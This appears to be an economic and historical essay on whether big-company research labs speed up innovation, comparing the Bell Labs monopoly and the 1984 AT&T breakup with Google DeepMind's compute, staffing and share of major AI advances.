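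Use of the transistor patents did not rise further when the royalties fell to zero in 1956. For this invention, offering anyone a licence on known terms, with some instruction, seems to have mattered more than making the licence free.

Historians generally attribute AT&T's generosity to the lawsuit. Its managers did not want to draw attention to the company's power by charging a lot for the most exciting invention of the decade. Nagler and colleagues also report that Jack Morton, who led the effort to produce transistors at scale, wanted to share the device so that Bell could learn from other companies' improvements. The two motives are hard to separate, but without the lawsuit AT&T would probably have offered stricter terms. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, counted the suit among the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

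The transistor only partly supports the argument for leaving large labs alone. AT&T's steady monopoly income paid for the invention, but the industry that grew out of it depended on other companies having access to the technology, which AT&T granted while the government was trying to break the company up.

### Products that AT&T held back

AT&T was less open about inventions that affected its own telephone business. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that managers kept it secret because they thought customers might make fewer calls for fear of being recorded, and treats this as an example of the replacement effect.

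Schnitzer and Watzinger give the mobile phone as another example in an article for general readers. Bell Labs developed many of the underlying technologies, yet Finns could buy mobile phones two years before Americans could. This example is weaker than the answering machine because a mobile network needs radio frequencies, and the FCC spent more than a decade deciding how to allot them. Commercial service also did not have to wait for the breakup, since the first American service opened in Chicago in October 1983, shortly before the breakup took effect.

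AT&T also kept other people's equipment off its lines. It threatened to disconnect customers who used the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic attachment that muffled the speaker's voice, until a court overruled the ban in 1956. In 1968 the FCC told AT&T to allow outside devices that did not harm the network. AT&T then required customers to rent a "protective device" for each one, at $10 plus $2 a month. Showalter and Edelson argue that this held back the modem, which lets computers exchange data over telephone lines. Bell's engineers had invented the modem in 1958 and AT&T sold it from 1959, but until 1977 the company stopped rivals from selling better or cheaper ones on equal terms.

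AT&T's most damaging misjudgement was about packet switching, the method the internet uses to carry data. A traditional telephone call occupies a whole circuit from start to finish, even while nobody is talking. Packet switching cuts messages into small pieces and sends them separately, so many users can share a line. AT&T leased dedicated circuits and charged for them by the minute, so a technology that let customers share circuits threatened its business. Paul Baran, one of the method's inventors, recalled that AT&T "fought it tooth and nail at the beginning".

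Bell Labs took no part in research on ARPANET, the government-funded network from which the internet developed, though AT&T leased it the lines. In 1971 the government offered to let AT&T take over the network and run it as a service. AT&T declined, saying it did not fit the company's strategy. AT&T later built its own packet network, Net 1000, and tried to design it so that it could eventually replace the entire telephone network. Net 1000 opened in 1982 and was unreliable and several times as expensive as its competitors. AT&T shut it down in 1986 after spending about $1 billion.

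Showalter and Edelson blame monopoly for this record, and most of it is consistent with a fear of losing existing income. But the 1956 decree probably contributed too. It kept AT&T out of the computer business, which gave the company reason to be wary of a network designed for computers. Some of Bell's inventions may have gone unused because a court order blocked the obvious way to sell them. A smaller company might also have misjudged packet switching, but its mistake would not have held up everyone else, because it would not have owned the lines.

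### The breakup of 1984

By the early 1970s, regulators had repeatedly ordered AT&T to let competitors connect to its network. MCI, a company that wanted to carry business calls by microwave, applied for its first licences in 1963 and waited until 1969 for approval. It then fought AT&T for years over access to the local lines. In April 1974, AT&T used a gap of a few days between two legal rulings to disconnect MCI's customers. The government filed its second lawsuit against AT&T that November.

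AT&T agreed to a settlement in January 1982. On 1 January 1984, seven independent regional companies, the "Baby Bells", took over its local telephone networks. AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access, and could buy equipment from any supplier. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, while the number of American firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

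Watzinger and Schnitzer measured the effect on invention by comparing technical fields in which Bell had obtained at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with neighbouring fields where it had been less active. Patenting in the two groups followed the same path until the announcement in 1982. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in the fields where Bell had been more active than the comparison would predict, with a wide plausible range of 7% to 31%. The central estimate amounts to 1,065 additional patents a year, about 2.6% of all those granted to American inventors.

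An increase in patents does not necessarily mean an increase in inventions. A new federal court for patent appeals opened in 1982, and companies facing new competitors may have wanted more legal protection. But research budgets at telecommunications companies unrelated to Bell rose from about 4% of sales to about 6% after the announcement, which suggests that they were doing more research as well as filing more patents. Leaving out software and data patents, where the rules had also changed, lowers the estimate only to 16%.

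The newcomers of 1984 were different from those of 1956. Companies that already held patents produced 63% of the increase, and most of these had worked in the same narrow field before. The breakup helped quickly because these companies already had the skills but lacked a customer. The country's largest buyer of telephone equipment had been buying from its own sister company.

Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches. The patent office divides each technology into fine categories, and after the breakup the number of categories with at least one new patent in a given year rose by 7% relative to the comparison fields. Excluding Bell's own patents, the increase was 9%. Inventors also cited Bell's work less, so they were not just refining its designs. This is some of the best evidence available on breadth, and in this case it favours the divided industry.

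Many people feared for Bell Labs when AT&T was split up. On the day the split took effect, the *New York Times* warned that the lab's research budget might shrink and its work might shift towards short-term products. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated what AT&T would have patented if it had stayed whole by combining the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to resemble Bell's record before 1982. Bell's successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a drop of 24%.

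Bell's successors produced about 16 more highly cited patents a year than a stand-in built to resemble Bell, which had earlier averaged 42 a year. Highly cited patents are those in the most-cited tenth for their field and year. The increase is less certain than the narrow statistical margins suggest, because the stand-in for this test is a blend of companies such as General Motors, DuPont and Kodak, whose fortunes in the 1980s had little to do with telephones. It is easier to believe that the number did not fall, since the raw count of Bell's highly cited patents also rose.

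The researchers also examined the government's 1911 breakup of Standard Oil, after which patenting in oil-related fields rose by about 15% relative to other fields. Standard Oil had used its control of oil transport much as AT&T used its local lines, and the similar result makes it less likely that the Bell findings were a fluke of the 1980s.

### What happened to the lab afterwards

Bell Labs' record does not fit Smith's account, in which the inventions stopped coming after the breakup. AT&T's spending on research and development rose from about $2 billion a year at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, according to a magazine report that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote, and about a tenth of the lab's budget still went to basic research. The lab's president said that ideas were turning into products about 30% faster. Work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 later earned four Nobel Prizes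 and three Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing. The winners included Yann LeCun, for research on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI.

But this evidence covers only the first few years. The prize period begins two years before the split took effect, and the old monopoly had hired many of the winners. A lab can keep producing results for a long time with the people and projects it already has, and the patent data stop in 1990, too early to show whether the lab was replacing those people and projects.

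Patents are also a poor measure of Bell Labs' most admired work. Information theory changed engineering everywhere, but nobody could patent its central theorems. A lab that gave up physics to concentrate on products might well file more highly cited patents than before. The data are therefore strong evidence against the claim that the breakup slowed invention in telecommunications, but only weak evidence against the claim that it harmed basic science.

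Bell Labs' steepest decline came later. In 1996 AT&T split again, this time by choice, and most of the lab went to Lucent, the new owner of the equipment business. Lucent flourished in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s but nearly failed when its customers stopped buying in 2001. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. In 2008 the merged company withdrew from most of the basic physics research that had made the lab famous, and in 2016 Nokia took over the company.

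The 1982 court order is a rather remote cause of decisions made in 1996 and 2008. Competition in long-distance calls would also have come without it. By 1978 the courts had forced AT&T to connect MCI's service for the general public, so AT&T could not have kept charging monopoly prices for those calls for much longer.

Companies that were not broken up also retreated from science. The government dropped its long-running case against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. IBM stayed whole but cut its research heavily in the early 1990s, after large losses. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), by the economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, documents the wider trend. Between 1980 and 2007, scientists at large companies in a range of industries published less, and investors came to place a lower value on corporate science while valuing patents as highly as before.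 Patents can hold up well while the science behind them shrinks, so a study based on patents would miss such a decline at Bell.

This general trend does not rule out the breakup as a partial cause. Brookings summarised two explanations for the trend, a narrower range of businesses and stronger competition, and the breakup brought both to AT&T. Before 1984, every household with a Bell telephone helped to pay for the lab, in good years and bad. Afterwards the lab depended on companies that could lose customers, as Lucent did in 2001. The old Bell System would probably have kept paying its researchers through such a slump by passing the cost on to its subscribers.

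A weaker version of Smith's claim therefore holds up. The breakup removed the protection for long-range research, and later shocks damaged that research. The gains were additional inventions in the 1980s and the earlier arrival of products that AT&T did not want to sell. Nobody has found a way to weigh the loss against these gains, because a single discovery as important as the transistor could outweigh many thousands of ordinary patents, and no one can say whether a protected Bell Labs would have made another.

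### How Bell differed from Google

Several features of the Bell System limit what its history can say about Google:

- **Prices.** Regulators set AT&T's prices, so it gained little by cutting research. No regulator sets Google's advertising prices, and whatever it saves on research it can keep. Google might therefore cut back after an order like that of 1956, even though AT&T did not.
- **Licensing.** After 1956 AT&T had to license its patents to others, so outsiders could use its inventions even when it ignored them. Google has no comparable duty for its AI research, and outsiders benefit mainly from what it chooses to publish or sell.
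- **Rivals.** Before 1984 AT&T had more than 80% of local service, long distance and telephone equipment, and no competitor came near its size. Google's AI researchers already face OpenAI and Anthropic. A breakup would add less competition to AI research than the 1984 split added to telecommunications.
- **Lines of business.** The 1956 decree confined AT&T to telecommunications. Google can take an invention into almost any market, so it has more ways to profit from basic research and fewer excuses for leaving a discovery unused.

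Schnitzer and Watzinger expect a gain like the one from the Bell breakup only where a company controls something that competitors in a neighbouring market must use, and where those competitors are ready to enter once they get access. Bell controlled the local telephone network, and equipment makers that already held patents were ready to enter. The tools that websites use to sell advertising space, which Google controls, resemble the telephone lines more closely than anything its AI researchers have produced.

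## What a laboratory gains and loses by pooling computing power and staff

Frontier AI research depends on enormous amounts of computing power, which hardly figured in the Bell story. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025. If this equipment is useful only in large blocks, splitting a lab could leave two teams that can't do what the single lab did before. If the teams can divide it between them, a split may do little harm, and the field may try more ideas.

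### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five leading labs in December 2025, covering research, training and running finished models for customers. The shares in the table are these estimates divided by 16 million H100s, the worldwide reference figure in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

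| Lab | H100 equivalents (millions) | 90% range (millions) | Share of world total | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | Mostly its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | Mostly its parent company |
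| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | Mostly its own |

These shares are rough. The world figure assumes that chips go into use about three months after their sale. Assuming a six-month delay instead lowers it to 12 million and raises every share by a third. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also acknowledges that some of DeepMind's capacity may support Google's ordinary products.

Ownership of AI computing power is much more concentrated than its use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned about 5%. Google owned about a quarter, but its lab DeepMind probably used less than half of that, because about half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business and its other products use some of the rest. Although Google had more chips than any other company, DeepMind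 had no clear lead over OpenAI, which owned very few.

The independent labs have since rented far more. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, against $433 million in all of 2023. The five big owners' investment has been growing faster than their income. In June Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If that happened, their profits no longer cover the cost of the machines, though those profits still make it easier to borrow.

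### Which inputs a lab can divide

The final training run, the long computation that produces a model for release, is the hardest input to divide, because two half-trained models are no substitute for one good one. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026, in which the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate.

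Suppose a run needs 60 units of computing power. A lab with 100 units can carry it out and have 40 left for other work. If that lab is split into two with 50 units each, neither can do the run alone, but one can rent the missing 10 units from the other. Together they then use 60 units for the run and have 40 for other work, as before. Splitting the lab prevents the run only if nobody will rent out the missing capacity at an acceptable price.

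Rivals do rent computing power to each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from xAI, now SpaceXAI, along with part of a second site, for a total of up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that computing power was falling short of demand despite record investment. Because DeepMind belongs to Google, it doesn't have to bargain with a competitor for its machines, an advantage that grows when chips are scarce.

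The illustration exaggerates how much of a lab's capacity one run takes up. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI's estimates, as reported by Aigazine, put the final run of GPT-4.5 at $400 million, or 8% of that. But if the run lasted three months and OpenAI spent evenly over the year, it took up 32% of the company's research computing capacity during those months. A lab half OpenAI's size would have needed 64%, so it could still have trained the model by postponing much of its other research. The final run of GPT-5, the next flagship, was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

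Most research computing goes to experiments, unreleased models and producing training data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The figures for two much smaller Chinese companies were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, with wide margins of error. The pattern also holds at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab that publishes its models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that development took 82% of the 8.3 million chip-hours used for its Olmo 3 models.

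Experiments are easier to divide between labs than a final training run because there are so many of them. Kyutai, a small non-profit lab, logged 3,534 training runs for the most innovative parts of its speech model Moshi, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026). Two labs that shared their results could each do half of those runs, while two that kept their results secret might each have to do all of them, for a total of 7,068.

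A lab can also save on experiments by watching its rivals. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a smaller share of their budgets on experiments, because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, so the evidence for it is thin.

If a lab were split, both halves could keep a full copy of the text it had already collected. But generating new data takes computing power, so a lab that is short of chips will increasingly be short of data as well. The Olmo team used 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate training examples. In the last stages of training its larger reasoning model, 87% of the energy went into producing practice answers for the model to learn from.

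In Epoch AI's 2024 study, staff made up 29–49% of development costs and hardware made up 47–67%. Most researchers could work in either half of a divided lab. The few people who can keep tens of thousands of chips running together are harder to divide, because both halves would need them.

Designing custom chips favours scale because a design costs the same however many chips the company makes. Google's lead in computing power comes from chips it designed itself. But other labs can use chips they didn't design. Anthropic rents chips designed by Google and Amazon, and planned to buy large numbers of Google's in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. An independent DeepMind could do the same, but it would have to pay the market price and compete with Google's other customers for supply.

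### Independent attempts and copied ones

A lab that pools its resources may lose variety in the approaches it tries. Suppose four labs each have a 30% chance of solving a problem. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. If all four use the same approach and therefore succeed or fail together, that chance is 30%.

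Several independent labs can match a pooled lab's chance of success even if each is much less likely to succeed alone. If a single pooled team would have a 30% chance, four independent teams with an 8.5% chance each would have about the same chance that at least one succeeds. But a large lab could run four independent teams itself and move chips to whichever showed the most promise. It would lose variety only if its managers backed one approach too early.

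Large technology firms' labs may well speed up frontier AI. However, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that leading labs tend to stick to proven methods because a failed run costs them so much, while labs with few chips have to take risks on methods that save computing power. Its examples are two techniques from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, one that reduces the memory a model needs and one that reduces the computing power needed for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The essay still gives two reasons to doubt that such labs innovate faster overall: rich labs can run more experiments, and they can hire more of the best people.

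Separate ownership also does not make attempts at a discovery independent. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs followed within months, some using several times less computing power. This brought the method to more users and made it cheaper. But the later models were hardly independent attempts at the original discovery, because their makers already knew that the method could work.

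### Whether one large staff beats several small ones

Suppose a lab's output equals its number of researchers raised to the power 0.8, so that doubling the staff raises output by 74%. One lab of 1,000 people then produces 251 units, while ten labs of 100 produce 39.8 each, or 398 in total. Some of the small labs' work will repeat what others among them have done. The single lab produces more, once duplicated work is excluded, only if duplication exceeds about 37% of the small labs' output, because the remaining 63% of 398 is 251.

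A breakup would rarely create ten labs. Two labs of 500 produce 289 units between them, and 13% duplication is enough to cancel their advantage over a single combined lab. The 13% figure is more relevant to undoing the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain. Two teams building the same kind of model could easily duplicate that much work.

The result also depends on why output grows more slowly than staff. In economists' models of research, an exponent below one usually represents duplicated work among all researchers working in parallel. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this exponent the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If duplication is the cause, dividing 1,000 researchers among ten companies does not remove it, and they still produce 251 units. Small labs do better only if large ones lose output to internal problems, such as slow approvals or queues for computing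 power.

Outsiders can't estimate the exponent for a single AI lab because labs publish little about their staff and spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list the figures that companies would have to release, including the number of researchers at each level of seniority and the computing power used for each kind of experiment.

### How far better methods depend on computing power

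Better methods could make up for some of the computing power a lab would lose if its chips were divided, but they may help small labs less than large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year, or even a tenth. They also cite evidence that efficiency in the first and largest stage of training grows 2.5-fold a year for big models but 1.5-fold for small ones. Over three years, those rates would make methods almost 16 times as efficient for a frontier lab but only 3.4 times as efficient for a small one.

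They use two formulas to show how losing computing power could affect a lab's capability. Let *A* be the quality of a lab's methods and *T* the computing power it uses for training. If capability is *A* × *T*, a lab with 100 of each scores 10,000, and halving its computing power cuts the score to 5,000. In an extreme alternative, good methods help only a lab with enough chips to exploit them, and capability is *T* times whichever of *A* and *T* is smaller. Halving the computing power then cuts the score to 2,500.

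Cunningham and colleagues offer the second formula only as a limiting case. If it were even roughly correct, splitting a lab's chips would greatly set back its research. But they also point out that labs may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Labs with fewer chips would have had reason to look for other methods.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power, and got opposite results from two models. In their main model, each readily substitutes for the other. When they allowed for experiments that must grow along with the largest AI models, they found the two to be strong complements, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips. The data were too limited to show which model is right.

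Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine that AI had multiplied their company's research labour by 900. The main conclusion from the interviews was that a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably still hold progress back.

Whitfill and two colleagues calculated in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that if computing power grew half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete would also grow about half as fast, or 45% more slowly if researchers' ideas count as a separate input. This strong result follows largely from the model's assumptions, and it concerns total computing power. A breakup that left the same number of chips in use would not cause such a slowdown unless dividing them made them less useful.

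Epoch AI doubts that a lab with a tenth of its rivals' computing power can keep up at the frontier. Copying published ideas helps rich labs too. Training on the answers of a rival's model could let a lab manage with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Z.ai's later results suggest that a lab with little computing power may be able to keep up after all. It spent only $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, and by September 2026 it ranked above Google in the model scores mentioned earlier, though it may have done so by following others.

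### AI agents as research labour

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, let a lab turn computing power directly into research labour. Anthropic built teams of Claude agents that propose ideas, run experiments in parallel and share their findings, and described adding agents as far easier and cheaper than adding people. It gave the agents well-specified problems and left the vaguer ones to human researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

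If agents improve AI fast enough, progress could keep accelerating without any more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's engineers estimate that Claude has made them four times as productive, which the economists think is too high. Even a fourfold gain works out to only 9% for each of the 16 points that Claude models gained between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. The economists expect the gain per point to rise. If it passes 15%, a small lead in models or chips could become a large one, and splitting the leading lab would then slow progress more than it would now.

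*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a July 2026 test in which researchers gave leading AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. R&D World notes that the sample was tiny and that the reviewers, who had written the original papers, knew a machine had produced the answers.

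The testers also could not fully use Anthropic's Fable 5, because the company deliberately limits the model's work on frontier AI research. The test therefore probably understates what Anthropic's own staff can achieve. If other labs restrict their models in the same way, researchers at leading labs will have better models to work with, as well as more chips.

As agents take over more of the work, a lab's research capacity will depend less on its headcount and more on its stock of chips. A remedy that divided Google's researchers but left it all the computing power might then do little to divide its research. Agents may also add little variety, because a thousand copies of one model could pursue the same ideas, like the four labs that copied a single approach. Several labs with different models might therefore explore more ideas than one lab with more agents.

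### Researchers without large computers

Most academics cannot get a frontier lab's level of computing power, whoever owns the lab. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Four such chips running all year provide about 35,000 chip-hours. Training Olmo 3.1, which is small compared with the leading models, took about 1.4 million chip-hours according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), or 39 years on four chips.

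Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, argue that the whole field suffers when a few companies hold most of the resources. Research concentrates on the problems that matter to those companies, and untested ideas may go unnoticed. Outsiders also need powerful machines to check the companies' models, and the companies have little reason to supply them. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that researchers who rely on a provider's cloud may drift towards topics that suit its platform.

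Laboratories can rent computing power instead of pooling it. Kyutai ran all its Moshi training and experiments on a commercial cloud. Training Olmo 3.1 cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, and training DeepSeek V3 cost about $5.6 million, but these sums exclude experiments. At the same hourly price, the whole development of Olmo 3 would cost about $17 million, even without the data generated on a government supercomputer. A well-funded institute can afford that, but an ordinary university group cannot. Renting has also become more expensive, as Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026.

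Another reply is that academics can work on efficient methods and theory, which need fewer chips. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) supports this, finding that very few papers at leading language-processing conferences used more than 32 processors, among those that stated their resources. But many papers did not state them, and the study covers only published work. Reinforcement learning is a better example. All the leading labs now use it, and Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award for founding the field, did his research on public grants. But if progress is faster at large scale, academics will find it hard to show that a new method works at that scale, where it matters most.

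American public funding is still small by comparison. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to shared computers, supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run its successor. Anthropic spends that much on computing power in about eight hours, though the award is not meant to cover all of the successor's computing. Public money on this scale can help academics test ideas and examine models, but not train a rival to the leading ones. Breaking up Google would do little to change that, because academics lack the money to rent chips.

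## Which organisations produced the main advances in AI

Universities once had the computing power to compete. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards made for video games to train AlexNet, the program that made deep neural networks the standard way to recognise images. The table starts with AlexNet and ends with the mathematical proofs of late 2026.

| Year | Advance | Where the researchers worked | Type | Who paid for the computing power |
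|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Deep image recognition (AlexNet) | University of Toronto | University | The researchers and their university |
| 2013 | Deep reinforcement learning (one program learns several video games) | DeepMind, before Google bought it | Independent lab | Start-up investors |
| 2014 | Attention (a network learns which words to consult) | Montreal and Bremen | University | Mainly Canadian public funds |
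| 2015 | Residual networks (much deeper networks become trainable) | Microsoft | Corporate lab | Microsoft |
| 2017 | Transformer (a text network built around attention) | Google | Corporate lab | Google |
| 2017 | Training on human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind | Independent and corporate | OpenAI's donors, and Google |
| 2020 | Scaling laws (how performance grows with size, data and computing power) | OpenAI | Independent lab | OpenAI's backers, including Microsoft |
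| 2020 | Large generative language models (GPT-3) | OpenAI | Independent lab | Mainly Microsoft |
| 2020 | Practical diffusion models (the basis of many image generators) | Berkeley | University | Google, which lent the chips |
| 2020 | Protein structure prediction (AlphaFold 2) | DeepMind | Corporate lab | Google |
| 2024 | Reasoning models (o1) | OpenAI | Independent lab | OpenAI's investors and customers, including Microsoft |
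| 2026 | Proofs of famous mathematical conjectures | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Independent labs | Their investors and customers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google |

The last row covers two sets of results. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

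### Independent labs with large firms' money

Of the twelve advances, large technology firms' own labs produced three alone and shared a fourth with OpenAI. Independent labs produced five and universities three. But large technology firms paid for at least some of the computing power behind nine of the twelve, including every one from 2015 on.

The classification of five entries therefore depends on whether we go by employer or by funder: the diffusion models, the 2026 proofs and OpenAI's other three advances. The large firms' share of the cost varied widely. Microsoft provided the machines on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, and Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, credit the two companies' 2019 partnership with helping OpenAI scale up quickly. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had many other investors and large revenues of their own, so it is hard to attribute their proofs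 to Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's profits.

OpenAI needed Microsoft too much to be classed as simply independent. But classing it as part of Microsoft would obscure the fact that OpenAI built GPT-3 and Microsoft's own researchers, who also had Microsoft's money, did not. This second point matters more for competition policy, because a remedy can change who owns a lab without stopping a rich firm from investing in it.

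Discovery Loop, founded in August 2026, is even harder to classify. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to start the company, and Google will be an investor and its cloud provider, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). If Discovery Loop makes a breakthrough, it could be cited as evidence both for and against the view that large technology firms' labs speed up frontier AI.

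The three advances made without any large firm are also the three oldest. Rising costs may help explain this. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. But cost does not explain why the transformer, Google's most important entry, came from a large firm. Its inventors trained the larger of their original models in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, which a well-equipped university group could have managed. Google paid the researchers and gave them the freedom to try the idea, but contributed only a little computing power.

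### The claim that Google made 85% of the innovations

One argument for reviewing Google's purchase of DeepMind is that the lab produced about 85% of the innovations behind the AI boom. The figure goes back to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, but in a 2023 magazine interview he put the share at 80 or 90% and was counting Google Brain as well as DeepMind. By February 2026 he was saying 90%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. In April he repeated that figure and added Google Research to the labs sharing the credit. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* calls the claim a "positioning statement as much as a historical claim". That seems fair, since Hassabis ran the merged lab and gave no list of innovations to check.

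Of the advances in the table, Google's labs produced the transformer and AlphaFold and shared the work on human feedback. DeepMind's video-game program counts as Google's only because Google bought the company shortly afterwards. That makes four of twelve at most, or 33%. Google's share would be larger on a longer list. *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis's announcement of the merger of the two labs, names nine achievements, six of which are missing from the table. The six include AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, and word2vec, a way to represent words as numbers. Adding all six, and nothing from anyone else, brings Google to ten of eighteen, or 56%.

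In a more careful count, Cottier and colleagues picked 26 innovations from a survey of large language models, each with at least one company behind it, and traced them to the earliest papers they could find. They credited Google with 14 (not counting DeepMind), OpenAI with 5 and Meta with 3. Going by the papers they list, DeepMind produced two more and shared credit with OpenAI for the use of human feedback. The two Google labs therefore account for 16 of the 26, or 17 including the shared one, which is roughly 62–65%.

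Even that figure is probably too high. The count leaves out innovations that came from universities alone, such as Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a network during training. It also divides some work into several entries, so the original transformer paper supplies three of Google's 14. The researchers also counted how often the ten largest documented models used each company's innovations, and found 55 uses of Google's, 19 of OpenAI's and 13 of Meta's. But Google and DeepMind had built four of those models themselves. Cottier and colleagues call their choices "somewhat arbitrary" and ask readers to treat this part of the study with particular caution.

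On one narrow measure, though, Hassabis is about right. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much computing power each new method saves in the first stage of training a language model. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the type of network that came before. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformers' advantage grows with scale.

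The researchers then projected these results to the largest models of 2023. They arrived at a total saving of 3,360-fold, of which the transformer supplied 352-fold. DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more data, known as Chinchilla, supplied another 3.7-fold. Savings of this kind multiply, so the researchers compared logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) = 88%

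Both methods came from Google's labs. However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while GPT-3 had 175 billion, so the projection extends far beyond the model sizes tested. The Chinchilla part of the saving also assumes that developers had been following OpenAI's earlier scaling laws, which the DeepMind finding corrected. Finally, the measure leaves out everything after the first stage of training, including human feedback and reasoning, where OpenAI led.

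Google's labs therefore deserve credit for well over half of the published methods used in the language models of 2023, but a much smaller share of AI's milestones since 2012. Neither figure measures how much later the same methods would have appeared without Google.

### What the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind changed

Before the merger in April 2023, DeepMind had long been fairly independent within Google. In a Fortune interview reported by Lichtenberg, Hassabis attributed the merger mainly to a shortage of chips, saying that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects. The merger gave DeepMind access to computing power at a scale it had previously lacked, and the combined staff worked on one family of models, Gemini. A year later, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced a further consolidation of its AI teams.

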